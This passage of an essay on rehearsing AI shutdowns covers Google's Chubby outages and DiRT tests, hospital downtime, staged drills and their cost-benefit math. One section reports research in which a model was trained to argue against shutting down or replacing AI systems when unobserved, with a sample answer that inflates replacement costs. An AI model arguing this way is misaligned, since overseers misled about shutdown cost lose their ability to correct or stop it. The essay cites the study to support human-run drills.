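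Google's general advice to engineers is "Don't overachieve", because users come to rely on the performance they get, whatever the owners promised. Besides taking a service offline, engineers can discourage this reliance by limiting some requests or designing the service so that it is no faster when few people are using it.

Planned outages keep the shutdown cost, C, low, and after each one Google can estimate C for a few minutes without Chubby. An engineer who later found a dangerous fault in Chubby could shut it down briefly without much fear of the consequences.

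Planned outages have drawbacks. They can inconvenience people who use Google's products and know nothing about Chubby or its target. Short outages also miss some problems. A program that keeps its own copy of the files it needs may run normally through a ten-minute outage but fail two hours into a longer one, when the copy expires. And if teams know the date, they can have someone ready to keep a fragile service running during the outage without repairing it.

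Alvidrez reports that the outages expose unreasonable dependencies soon after teams add them, but he doesn't say how many dependencies were found or how many real outages were avoided. Even so, Chubby is probably the closest precedent for an AI shutdown drill, because the danger came from people relying on a system that worked well.

### Google's disaster tests

Google also runs much larger tests, called DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing). The program began in 2006 with role-playing exercises, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Communications of the ACM's *Weathering the Unexpected* describes the later program as an annual event that occupies hundreds of staff for several days. Testers break live systems and forbid some experts and managers to help, so that everyone else finds out whether they can cope without them.

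One exercise simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The testers took down a real data center and disconnected the headquarters from the network. The table lists some plans that failed in this and other exercises.

| The plan | What happened |
|---|---|
| If the data center failed, teams would run its services on their office workstations | Testers had cut off the headquarters too, and a login failure locked most teams out of their workstations |
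| Offices elsewhere would receive the alerts | The setting that redirects alerts depended on a system that the outage had affected |
| A backup would replace the system that tracks approvals | The backup worked, but the key approvers were all at headquarters, and only they could name replacements |
| Staff would join an emergency conference call | One person found the instructions and joined. In the next drill more than 100 people found them, but the line held only 40 |
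| A data center would buy generator fuel through an emergency spending procedure | Staff there didn't know where to find the procedure, and an employee offered to put the six-digit bill on his own credit card |

Several of these plans failed because no one available had the right permission or information, and more backup machines would not have solved that problem. A tabletop exercise, in which staff only talk through a scenario, would probably not have revealed that the conference line was limited to 40 callers.

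Google has rules for keeping its DiRT tests under control. Technical staff from several departments review each test and the plan for undoing it beforehand. Teams can exempt a service they know would fail, but it then counts as having failed. During the event, a command center monitors every test and reverses any that gets out of hand. Even so, DiRT has caused accidental outages and lost Google some revenue.

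Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test that went wrong. Engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to see what depended on it. Within minutes, employees and outside users lost access to important systems. The engineers assumed that their test was to blame and called it off without waiting for proof. That was sensible, because ending a drill early does little harm. But their procedure for undoing the test failed because nobody had tried it beforehand, and it took them up to an hour to restore access in other ways. Google now requires engineers to test the undo procedure before any test on that scale.

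Years of drills did not find every weakness. Krishnan, who wrote about DiRT for Google, told Network Computing that Hurricane Sandy "corrected a lot of our assumptions". In February 2017, when DiRT was more than ten years old, a fault logged 350 million users out of their devices and services. Walcer, Guliani and colleagues recall in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* that teams had expected to manage the incident over Google's own chat and video services, which required a login.

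Preparation seems to have limited the damage from an outage at Meta. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty update that stopped the software managing programs in one data center. Engineers could not undo the update in the usual way, which relied on that software. They sent users to other data centers and restarted the system with separate recovery tools, which they had tested in advance. Lopreiato and colleagues believe the incident would have been much worse without this preparation. They still worried that engineers used the tools too rarely to be confident under stress, and Meta now has regular, mandatory team drills.

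### Hospitals without electronic records

Most hospitals now keep prescriptions, test results and patients' histories in electronic records. When the system goes down unexpectedly, staff have to take over using paper methods they rarely practice, as Larsen, Rao and Sasangohar point out in *Understanding the scope of downtime threats*.

Researchers searched 80,381 reports of patient-safety incidents and found 76 that explicitly involved an electronic records outage. In 35 of those (46%), the hospital had no downtime procedure or staff did not follow it. Staff carried out the procedure successfully in only 21 cases (28%). Almost half of the incidents involved laboratory orders and results, and staff also commonly had trouble identifying patients and passing on clinical information.

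These percentages don't describe outages in general, because people file reports when something goes wrong. A hospital that switched smoothly to paper would not appear in the data. But the 21 cases show that incidents can happen even when staff follow the procedure, so the procedure itself may be inadequate.

Outages also cause delays and errors. At two hospitals in the mid-Atlantic United States, laboratory results took on average 62% longer during downtime. At King's College Hospital in London, critical care staff had to move 47 patients' prescriptions onto paper during an unplanned outage. Mehta and colleagues later found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy, which they reported at the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2019). Pharmacists had double-checked the paper charts inconsistently because of the outage's timing.

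A planned outage can go much better. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that shut down its information system from 2:00 to 3:30 in the morning. Staff had notice and an emergency prescription program. They issued 22 prescriptions, which took about 19 minutes on average from issue to completion. That seems tolerable, but the load was light, so the result is weak evidence of how a sudden outage at midday would go.

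In *No paper, but the same routines*, a study of two Norwegian hospitals, physicians called short outages hectic but reported no resulting problems for patients. One senior doctor estimated that paper records had been available at night only 80 to 90% of the time, so even a computer system with occasional outages was an improvement. However, those doctors had worked with paper quite recently. Many younger doctors have never run a ward on it and would have to learn how.

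Longer breakdowns are less well understood. In a Swedish county of 457,000 people, the electronic records failed for several days, and it was unclear when they would be restored. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* examined that failure and found surprisingly few others described in the medical literature. Experts interviewed for *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology*, a 2026 study of Austrian pathology laboratories, wanted hospitals to test their downtime procedures and name who decides when to use them. They also wanted a set process for reconciling paper and electronic records afterward, as part of the restart.

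There appears to be no controlled trial of downtime drills. The nearest good evidence comes from maternity wards, where staff rehearse emergencies such as severe bleeding. In *Does Training in Obstetric Emergencies Improve Neonatal Outcome?* (2006), Draycott and colleagues compared births at a hospital in Bristol, England, before and after it introduced such training. The share of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth fell from about 87 to 45 per 10,000, but other changes over the same period may have contributed to the fall.

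A later trial in Scotland tested the training more rigorously. Lenguerrand and colleagues (2020) had 12 maternity units start it at randomly assigned times and followed about 87,000 births. After adjustment for changes over time, the odds of a baby being in poor condition were 21% lower with the training. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 37% reduction to a 1% increase, so the apparent benefit could be due to chance. Two of the 12 units never introduced the training, which may have hidden some of its effect. Drills probably help, but by less than the Bristol figures suggest, and an organization can fail to hold them even after agreeing to.

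### Required tests of emergency stops

In some industries, regulators require companies to test their emergency stops. Of these, automated trading is the closest to AI. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unwanted orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, staff tried to fix the problem by removing new code from the servers where it was working correctly, which made it worse.

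European rules that took effect in 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. Each firm must also have a continuity plan and test it every year. The plan has to cover shutting down an algorithm, training staff, and managing the orders and positions left behind. But firms seldom publish the test results, so outsiders can hardly judge how demanding the tests are.

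American rules for offshore oil platforms require operators to test the emergency shutdown system every month, using a different shutdown station each time and closing the valve on at least one well.

Frequent tests matter because a broken emergency stop can look exactly like a working one until someone uses it. Suppose hidden faults appear at a rate of λ per year, and a test every T years finds and fixes them. On average a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval between tests, so the stop is broken for a fraction of the time equal to roughly

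λ × T / 2,

as long as faults are rare. With one fault every ten years, annual tests leave the stop broken about 5% of the time, and monthly tests about 0.4%.

This calculation assumes that the test would reveal the fault. In 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 workers. The crew had regularly tested the blowout preventer, a stack of valves meant to seal the well in an emergency. The US Chemical Safety Board later found faulty wiring in the preventer's emergency controls that the routine tests had not revealed.

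### How strong is the evidence?

Netflix's controlled experiments compare users who experience a failure with users who don't. They can show that people still watch videos when bookmarks fail, but not that chaos engineering has prevented any serious outages. Showing that would require knowing how many outages Netflix would have had without chaos engineering, which no one can observe.

Evidence about whole programs comes mostly from the people who run them. Richard Crowley, for example, writes in a book from O'Reilly that more than twenty exercises at the messaging company Slack exposed vulnerabilities and changed many teams' plans. Such reports are convincing about the weaknesses found, because they are specific and often embarrassing, but much less so about how much harm the repairs prevented. Companies that tried drills and gave up also have little reason to write about it. A large company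 could find out more by randomly choosing which of its services to include in drills for a year, then comparing the number of real outages in the two groups.

Drills can also turn into performances. Google at first required DiRT tests to be safe and non-disruptive, and it admits that some were not very useful. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of chaos engineering, found that relatively few sources discussed experimenting on live systems, although Basiri and colleagues consider that a basic principle. Even a realistic exercise achieves little if nobody acts on it. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana spent five days planning for a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, that flooded New Orleans. Much of that planning was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later.

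At worst, a drill can cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 26, 1986 happened during a safety test. Engineers wanted to know whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until backup generators started. They had disabled some safety systems for the test. After a delay of about nine hours, the test fell to a night shift that had not prepared for it. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, a flaw in the control rods briefly increased the reactor's power, and the reactor exploded within seconds. Few AI drills could cause comparable harm, but a hospital or power company should still cancel a drill if the people who prepared for it have gone home.

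### From servers to AI

The reasoning behind the Chubby outages applies to AI almost unchanged. Switching off an insurer's claims component for an hour would reveal many of the other teams that depend on it. The insurer can do this without its supplier's cooperation by blocking its own connection to the model. Google's experience with undoing tests is also relevant, because a drill would become a real outage if the claims component didn't restart.

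Finding a fallback is harder for AI than for servers. Customers notice nothing when Chaos Monkey shuts down a server, because an identical one takes over. The insurer has to replace its AI with slower and possibly less practiced people, so even a successful drill may delay some claims. A one-hour drill is also weak evidence of how staff would cope on the third day of an outage, when they are tired and the backlog is growing.

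Most organizations also have far fewer cases to compare than Netflix does. If the AI gets 1% of payments wrong and the fallback gets 3% wrong, the insurer would have to check about 760 payments from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it sent 40 of its 400 daily payments to the fallback, collecting enough fallback payments would take 19 days.

The most important difference is that a crashed server is obvious, while a failing model, like the credit model in Shelby's example, may keep giving plausible answers. Tseitlin observed in 2013 that even an unhealthy server is harder to detect if it is still working. Netflix's count of started videos reveals many such problems, but a count of processed claims would not reveal bad decisions. Google's chapter on service levels describes correctness as important but usually not the reliability engineers' responsibility, because it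 often depends on the data. A company that copies Google's drills could therefore leave nobody responsible for checking the model's answers.

A drill that begins with someone switching off the AI lets staff practice the fallback, but it doesn't let them practice noticing the fault or deciding to stop. Claymore's manager knew about the explosion on Piper Alpha within minutes and still took about an hour to act. When a model is failing, staff may not even know that there is a decision to make. To let staff practice noticing faults, testers would have to plant believable wrong answers and measure how long people took to spot them. Like Latency Monkey, such a test could be too dangerous to run unless the testers kept the wrong answers from reaching real customers.

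## How can an AI shutdown be rehearsed?

If a drill begins before the decision to shut down, staff can practice noticing a fault and deciding to stop the system. Scopelliti's article for the Business Continuity Institute, *What Happens When AI Becomes Part of the Crisis?*, separates two scenarios. In the easier one, the AI is unavailable, so everybody knows there is a problem. In the harder one, the AI is wrong but still running with all its permissions. Scopelliti calls the time between an AI system overstepping its authority and people noticing the "detection gap".

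An organization can work up to the harder scenario in five stages. It starts with a tabletop exercise and then practices on a test copy of the system. The third stage is a live drill, in which staff actually switch the component off, but only for a small share of the work. The last two stages are a full live drill at a quiet time and, for some components, an unannounced drill.

### Preparation

The warning signs in the scenario should be ambiguous, as they usually are in real incidents. *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* (Leach, 2026) suggests combining a model that fails silently, trouble at the supplier and a decision to suspend the AI. For example, the drill could involve an insurer whose AI sorts incoming claims by urgency. At 9:10 a customer complains that the AI marked a flooded house as routine. By 9:40 it has marked 12% of the morning's claims as urgent, when 15% is normal.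 At 10:15 the supplier announces that it is looking into quality problems for some customers. Each sign could be a false alarm, and somebody has to decide whether to wait for more. In some drills they should all be false alarms, so that staff see that managers don't get into trouble for stopping the AI needlessly.

The plan names the person who can order the stop, and a deputy. In at least one drill, the organizers should make the first person unreachable so that the deputy gets some practice.

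Organizers also write down what they expect to happen, as Netflix's engineers do before an experiment in chaos engineering. The prediction needs numbers, as in "staff will sort every urgent claim within four hours", because almost any result would fit a vague prediction such as "staff will cope".

Finally, organizers work out who could be hurt if the fallback fails, and how to protect them. The insurer could keep its AI running where staff in the drill can't see it, while a small second team watches its output and handles any urgent claim the staff miss. This tests the fallback fairly well but doesn't test the switch, because the AI is still on. Every live drill also needs a person whose only job is to watch for harm and who can end the drill without asking anyone. In a hospital, a nurse is more likely than an IT manager to know which patient can't wait twenty minutes for a paper chart. Josephson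 (2026), in *The next cybersecurity test is whether care can continue*, recommends that hospitals test fallback procedures with the people who deliver care, and decide how to reconnect.

### The five stages

A tabletop exercise takes a few hours and puts no customer at risk. Staff find out whether they agree on who decides, whom to call and what the fallback is, and they often discover that two departments were counting on the same people. They learn almost nothing about how fast the fallback would be, because they only describe the work, such as sorting claims by hand, without doing it. The organizers should stop the exercise if a real incident begins, or if the group finds a gap that makes the rest of the scenario pointless, such as nobody having the authority to stop the AI.

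Engineers can use the real switch on a test copy. Several security chiefs told Leach that when they tested a kill switch, they discovered that some AI services could not stop at once and that making sure they had ended took a series of isolation steps. It is much better to discover such problems on a copy. Organizers can also run what is sometimes called a reliance drill, planting wrong answers among old claims to see whether staff reject them, without affecting any customer. Since the organizers know exactly what the copy did, they can check whether staff can reconstruct it from the logs, which Scopelliti counts among the five things people must be able to do to regain command of an AI agent. However, a test copy lacks the software from other teams that has come to depend on the real component, and its users are under no pressure. The organizers must stop the rehearsal immediately if the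 copy reaches anything real, for example by emailing an actual claimant.

A live drill on 5% of the work gives staff real claims, including some with missing photographs and angry customers. Staff learn whether they can do the job to the normal standard and how long one claim takes. The drill doesn't show whether they could handle all the claims, or how a full shutdown would affect other teams, whose software may run normally while the AI still handles the other 95%. The organizers should return the claims to the AI if an urgent one waits longer than the agreed limit, if errors clearly exceed the AI's usual rate, or if something else goes wrong in the company that day.

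Only a full live drill shows what depends on the component, including other AI components that may react to the shutdown. Scopelliti imagines an agent that wrongly isolates a healthy system, a second that responds to the outage by redirecting traffic, and a third that treats the changed network as a new emergency. A drill could set off something similar if a monitoring agent misclassified the shutdown as a crash and restarted the component. Engineers should therefore test the restart beforehand, and the organizers should end the drill if staff can't keep up with urgent work or if an outside organization loses a service it needs. Holding the drill at a quiet time limits the damage, but it leaves the fallback untested at peak load, and the best staff may be off that day.

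In an unannounced drill, staff don't know the warning signs are simulated, so the organizers can see whether anyone notices them and whether the right people answer the phone. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) notes that fallback procedures have to work when time is short and the person best able to help may be busy elsewhere. A scheduled drill rarely tests that, because everyone has set aside time for it. A few controllers must know about the drill, and they need a code word that means "this part is real". They should reveal the exercise before anyone does anything hard to undo, such as notifying a regulator or telling customers about a breach. Even an unannounced drill won't show how people cope in the second week of an outage.

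Not every component has to go through all five stages. An unannounced rehearsal in an intensive care unit would be reckless, and a tool that drafts newsletters hardly needs more than a tabletop exercise.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Time to decide | From the first warning sign to the decision to stop |
| Time to stop | From the decision to the component's last action, including jobs it had already started |
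| Time to stable work without AI | From the stop until staff have kept up the predicted pace and accuracy for a full hour |
| Errors | Wrong decisions in a random sample, checked by someone who doesn't know whether a person or the AI made them |
| Backlog | Items waiting at the end of each hour, with urgent items counted separately |
| Staff able to take over | People on the current shift who have recently done the work without AI |
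| Time to a safe restart | From the end of the repair until the component meets its restart criteria and resumes normal work |

The first measure combines the time staff take to notice the fault with the time they take to decide. A 55-minute delay calls for better monitoring if staff spent 50 minutes noticing the fault, but for clearer authority or less fear of blame if they noticed in five minutes and spent the rest arguing. Observers should therefore record both times, and also how long it took to get help from someone who understood the system.

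Many organizations don't know their time to stop. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, asked poll respondents how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident. Of the respondents, 32% believed they could do it within an hour, 7% said it would take longer, and 56% did not know. Some of the 32% may be wrong, given what the security chiefs discovered when they tried it.

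Organizations can easily overstate how many staff are able to take over. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) examines whether people can still catch errors when the automated checker is unavailable, and warns that average availability does not describe readiness. If an insurer has 40 people who can sort claims by hand, with 30 available on an average day but only four on Christmas night, it should report four. The paper also considers whether the available experts can keep working until extra training or help takes effect. If those four can keep going for two days and retraining their colleagues takes a week, the insurer has a five-day gap.

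A drill usually has no fault to repair, so staff measure the restart by running the tests as if a repair had just finished. They shouldn't skip the tests just because they know the component is healthy. Leach argues that a system is not recovered if people bring it back online before validating its behavior, and the validation may well take longer than everything before it.

### An insurer's drill, with invented figures

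In this example with invented figures, an insurer larger than the one in the earlier examples uses AI to sort 10,000 claims a day. Of these, 1,500 are urgent, mostly from people whose homes are unsafe. Managers wrote a shutdown plan that assumed staff could sort 3,000 claims a day by hand, twice the number of urgent ones. They also set an impact tolerance that allows a backlog of up to 20,000 claims but does not allow any urgent claim to wait overnight.

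In the first live drill, the insurer sends 5% of the claims, or 500 a day, to its staff. They sort all of them with few mistakes, and the drill succeeds. But the whole team is available for those 500 claims, so the insurer learns only that its staff can sort at least 500 a day.

Next it switches the AI off for all claims on a quiet day. Staff sort 150 claims an hour, compared with the 375 implied by the plan. At 150 an hour, they would get through 1,200 in an eight-hour day, leaving at least 300 urgent claims waiting at the end of the first day. The true number would be far higher, because the AI had been picking out the urgent claims. If staff took claims in order of arrival, they would get through 12% of them, including only about 180 of the 1,500 urgent ones.

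The organizers have set a limit for the drill. To sort 1,500 urgent claims in eight hours, staff would need to get through about 190 an hour, even if they could tell which claims were urgent. After two hours they are still sorting only 150 an hour, so the organizers end the drill and turn the AI back on. It sorts the waiting claims before anyone has to spend a night in a flooded house.

The insurer would have found the problem earlier if its small drill had sent 5% of the claims to 5% of the staff. Those staff could have handled about 60 claims a day, but about 75 of their 500 claims would have been urgent. They would have failed to finish the urgent claims on the first day, with only a few customers affected. The full drill is still worth holding, because shrinking the team along with the work hides some bottlenecks, such as a single supervisor who must approve every urgent claim.

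The insurer then retrains its staff and writes some simple sorting rules. The claim form now asks whether anyone is hurt and whether the home is safe to sleep in, and staff start with the claims where the answer is worrying. In the next full drill they sort claims at a rate of 2,500 a day, enough for all 1,500 urgent claims and 1,000 others. The remaining 7,500 join the backlog, which reaches the limit after

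20,000 / 7,500 ≈ 2.7 days,

or about 64 hours. Managers who see a worrying alarm can now stop the AI knowing that urgent claims will get same-day attention, and that they have about two and a half days to fix the fault or find more help. Before the drills they had a plan with a capacity two and a half times the real one, and would have found out during an emergency.

### Could an institution run for 72 hours without AI?

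A proposal on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, would have institutions prove that they can operate for 72 hours without AI while keeping errors within agreed limits. The insurer would still fail this test by about eight hours. Its staff would have to sort at least 3,334 claims a day to last 72 hours, more than the 3,000 in the original plan.

The proposal is meant to prevent what Shelby objects to, fallbacks that exist only on paper. The fallback would have written triggers, such as corrupted sensor data or an operator's sense that something is off, and operators would be allowed to act on them without waiting for a distant AI team. The institution would then report how long people took to regain safe control, how many errors they made and what share of staff had ever taken part in a drill with the AI off.

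The main illustration is a chemical plant. Plants have separate safety systems that can bring a unit to a safe state within seconds without any AI, but people might not be able to keep the unit running afterward. In the scenario, an AI has been adjusting a high-pressure distillation column and filtering its alarms for three years. It starts to recommend more aggressive settings, the column begins to oscillate, and operators switch the AI off. They expect to stabilize the column within 15 to 30 minutes, but it takes considerably longer, and one junior operator realizes that they have never run it without the AI outside training slides. The exercise is hypothetical and no plant has held it, so it shows what a drill could look for but is not evidence of how long real operators would need.

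An organization would do better to base the length of a rehearsal on its own impact tolerance and on how long a repair might plausibly take than to adopt a standard 72 hours. A hospital could fail within ten minutes, while customers of Fable 5 had to do without it for 19 days. The 72-hour standard does have some merit. It covers several shifts, so tiredness and backlog have time to build up, and a fixed number is hard to evade.

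A live 72-hour drill can also cause harm because the insurer would knowingly exceed its own limit on the third day. It could instead give a tenth of the claims to a tenth of the staff for three days while the AI sorts the rest. The backlog would be about 2,250 claims, which the AI could clear afterward.

### Why not ask the AI what a shutdown would cost?

Asking a model to estimate the shutdown cost, C, is much quicker than holding a drill, but the model might overstate the cost of replacing an AI system. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this behavior shutdown avoidance. A model that behaves this way argues against shutting down, replacing or scaling back itself or another AI system, while "dressing self-preservation up as practical concern". It might cite the risks of the transition, the money already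 spent or the knowledge the company would lose.

In one example, an executive at a healthcare software company wants help announcing that the company will drop an AI documentation tool to save $95,000 a year. The misaligned answer urges the executive to reconsider, claiming that without the tool, engineers would spend 8 to 12 hours a week writing documentation, at a cost of about $180,000 a year. The answer's weekly figures work out to $400 an hour for an engineer's time. At $100 an hour, the work would cost between $42,000 and $62,000 a year, and dropping the tool would still save money. Because the answer looks like careful analysis, a busy executive could easily miss the hourly rate behind it.

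This doesn't show that the behavior is common. Kane and colleagues deliberately created it so that they could test a detection method on a known hidden behavior. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write such answers as training data, then trained a small open model to argue this way whenever its instructions indicated that nobody would review its replies. The experiment does suggest that the habit could be hard to spot, since ten kinds of probing prompt failed to distinguish the trained model from a control model without the habit. Their own method succeeded, but it involves retraining part of the model, which a company that rents one usually can't do.

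An honest model could raise the same objections, since replacing a system carries risks and takes time. Managers can't tell from the wording whether the model is honest, but a drill makes that question less important. Even a modest overstatement of the shutdown cost can matter. In the earlier example, the cost was $0.5 million, low enough for a single alarm to justify a stop. If a model persuaded the managers that the cost was $1 million, the threshold for stopping would rise to 5%, just above the 4.3% chance of serious trouble, and they would leave the component running.

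A model can still help list what might break. People should then measure the hours, errors and backlog in drills and do the calculation themselves.

### How drills turn into performances

People who organize a drill generally want it to go well, and they can arrange that without lying. They can choose a quiet day, warn everybody, put the most experienced people on shift and leave out the one function that nobody knows how to replace. The insurer's 5% drill passed in much the same way, although nobody had set out to make it easy.

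Organizations can be very confident after little testing. DRJ, a trade publication on disaster recovery, reports on an industry study in which 78% of security leaders had high confidence in their defenses against attacks, although one-off tabletop exercises and certification courses were still among their most-used forms of training. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) covers failures of AI agents, which are closer to shutdowns. Companies said they were ready for such failures, but few tested their recovery often, and they did not check their backups more in the days and weeks after outside events that might have served as a warning. The researchers suggested using such events as a cue for short, repeatable checks. For instance, when a supplier's outage is in the news, the insurer could run ten old claims through its manual process that afternoon.

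The best protection is to take the choices away from the team under test. Someone outside the team should pick the date and scenario, and draw the staff at random from whoever is on shift. The organizers should set the prediction and the pass marks beforehand, and an observer should record the times. Afterward, each failure needs a named owner, a deadline and a repeat of the part that failed. Shelby wants firms to treat the discovery of a fictional fallback as among the most important findings. That seems right, but it will backfire if the person who reports one suffers for it, because the next team will avoid finding any.

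A long run of passes should make managers suspicious. Even if ten comparable drills in a row succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in four, at 95% confidence. If the organizers have repeated the same scenario ten times, staff have probably memorized it.

### Has anyone held such a drill?

No organization other than AI developers appears to have published an account of switching off its AI to see whether work could continue without it, though some probably do this privately. In ISACA's poll of more than 3,400 professionals, 12% said their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. But such tests don't necessarily show whether staff can do the work without AI.

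America's largest banks are planning how to protect accounts, reassure customers and keep operating after a large AI-related attack, according to *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (Mills, 2026). *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the G7's finance ministers have approved tabletop exercises about frontier AI. Both efforts deal mainly with attacks from outside, and neither report mentions a bank practicing without its own AI. Some of the planning would also help with a shutdown, since a bank that can run by hand after an attack can presumably do so after switching off its AI.

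A team at KAIST, a technical university in South Korea, has come closer to an actual rehearsal by asking knowledge workers to stop using tools like ChatGPT and keep a diary. Hong reports that even a temporary suspension significantly disrupted their work. The study covered only ten frequent users over four days, according to AI Productivity's *Researchers Studied What Happens When You Take ChatGPT Away*. An employer can use diaries to see where people get stuck, but not to measure how much output the whole team would lose.

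Some programmers also give up AI voluntarily. The website No AI Fridays invites software teams to turn off their coding assistants for one day a week. Its creator, who calls himself the CEO of the web-programming library HTMX, says he has made this mandatory, though the site is full of jokes and he seems to be the only person listed on it so far. He wants to keep programmers' skills fresh and make coding fun again. A team that did this every week and recorded its output would still get an easy, regular estimate of how much slower it is without AI.

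## When is rehearsal worth its cost?

Shutdown drills cost money whether or not anything goes wrong. Staff spend time practicing, customers wait longer, and engineers put off other work. In return, the organization can stop its AI more cheaply when a warning comes. Nobody appears to have published the costs and savings of a real AI shutdown drill, so the calculations here use invented figures.

Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples has $20 million of harm at stake and receives three separate warnings in one year, with a 30%, a 10% and a 4% chance of harm. Without drills, the shutdown cost, C, is $4 million and the stop threshold is 20%, so the insurer stops only for the first warning. With four drills a year at $0.3 million each, C is $0.5 million and the threshold is 2.5%, so it stops for all three.

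| | Without drills | With drills | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% warning | Stops: $4.0 million | Stops: $0.5 million | $3.5 million |
| 10% warning | Runs on: $2.0 million on average | Stops: $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 4% warning | Runs on: $0.8 million on average | Stops: $0.5 million | $0.3 million |
| Four drills | None | $1.2 million | −$1.2 million |
| Total | $6.8 million | $2.7 million | $4.1 million |

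About two-thirds of the $5.3 million saved on the three warnings comes from the first, when the insurer would have stopped the system with or without rehearsal. So even managers who are sure they wouldn't hesitate have a reason to rehearse.

The insurer pays for drills every year, but the warnings may not come every year. A year of drills costs $1.2 million, and three such warnings make them worth $5.3 million, so the drills pay if the three warnings come more often than once every

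5.3 / 1.2 ≈ 4.4 years.

On average, the insurer gains about $1.45 million a year if they come every two years and loses about $0.67 million a year if they come every ten.

Frequent weak alarms can also justify drills. The monitor in the first section's example raises about 5.4 alarms a year, each with a 4.3% chance of serious trouble. Being able to stop the system cheaply would save the insurer about $0.37 million per alarm, or $2 million a year, which is more than the drills cost.

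### Changing the assumptions

The calculation assumes that stopping the system prevents all the harm. Suppose instead that the insurer acts too late to prevent half of it. Stopping then prevents only $10 million of harm. Without drills, the threshold for stopping rises to 40%, so the insurer keeps the system running even after the 30% warning. With drills, the threshold is 5%, so the insurer stops the system for each of the first two warnings. The drills still save money, but only $3 million.

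The calculation also assumes that drills really lower C, which they do only if somebody repairs what they expose.

| Assumption | Saving from the three warnings | Drills pay if the warnings come more often than every |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $5.3 million | 4.4 years |
| Stopping averts only half the harm | $3.0 million | 2.5 years |
| Drills lower C only to $2 million | $2.0 million | 1.7 years |
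| Both of these | $1.0 million | 10 months |
| Each true chance of harm is half the stated one | $3.9 million | 3.3 years |

Exaggerated warnings change the result fairly little, because most of the saving comes from making the first stop cheaper. The result depends much more on how far the drills lower C, which the insurer can measure. A larger potential harm makes the drills worth more only up to a point. An insurer facing a $200 million loss would stop for all three warnings even without drills, so the drills could save it at most $3.5 million per warning.

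### How often should an organization hold drills?

Four drills a year is a guess. The right number depends partly on how quickly people lose the ability to work without the AI. Some of the best evidence on how often people need to practice comes from training in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), because a manikin can measure every chest compression.

*Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019) describes a trial in which 167 people were randomly assigned to practice every month or every 3, 6 or 12 months. A year later, 58% of the monthly group could perform excellent CPR for two minutes, compared with 26% of those who practiced every 3 months, 21% every 6 months and 15% every 12 months. Increasing practice from yearly to quarterly therefore helped far less than increasing it from quarterly to monthly.

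By contrast, a smaller trial, *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills* (Silva, Couto and colleagues, 2025), found no difference between medical students who practiced every three months and those who practiced every six. But with only 43 students, it was too small to detect anything but a large difference. The students had also typically performed CPR on real patients two or three times in the previous six months, which may have kept them in practice.

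The American Heart Association's *Part 12* (2025), the training chapter of its resuscitation guidelines, recommends refresher sessions but cites a study in which attendance fell as sessions became more frequent. Short sessions may reduce this problem. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of CPR retraining for children's emergencies, concludes that as little as two minutes of training a month could help people keep the skill.

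Accuracy seems to fade faster than speed. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Without practice, people lost half their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. If the same is true of sorting claims, staff could work almost as fast as ever while making more mistakes, and a drill that measured only speed would not detect those mistakes. Claims work is mostly mental, though, and Arthur and colleagues found that mental skills fade faster than physical ones.

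People who have never done the work without AI need more than refreshers. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls their problem "never-skilling". Certification doesn't guarantee competence. When Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020) tested 475 nursing students certified in basic life support, in *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, the students' average scores were below the pass mark. Over four sessions, students who trained on consecutive days improved more than those who trained quarterly. An insurer should therefore train new staff intensively at first and space out the sessions later.

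Some regulators set a minimum amount of practice. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, American airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. Reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter, and those who don't must complete 40 hours under supervision before they can resume.

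Individual practice is cheap enough to do often. If 40 claims handlers each spent half an hour a month sorting old claims by hand, at $60 an hour, the insurer would pay $1,200 a month. It could then save full drills, which cost $300,000 each, for things individual practice can't test, such as the switch, the handover and the other teams' software.

How often to hold full drills depends on how quickly C rises between them, as staff leave and engineers build new software on top of the component. Let D be the cost of a drill, n the number of stops a year and g the yearly rise in C without a drill. If the insurer holds a drill every T years, the drills cost D/T a year. A stop comes on average halfway between two drills, so the rise in C adds n × g × T / 2 a year. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

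T = √(2D / (n × g)).

Suppose C rises by $0.1 million a month, or $1.2 million a year, and the insurer makes two stops a year. The best interval is then six months, at a total cost of $1.2 million a year. The total would be $1.5 million with either quarterly or yearly drills, so a moderate error in the interval isn't very expensive. Because of the square root, an insurer with four times as many stops needs drills only twice as often.

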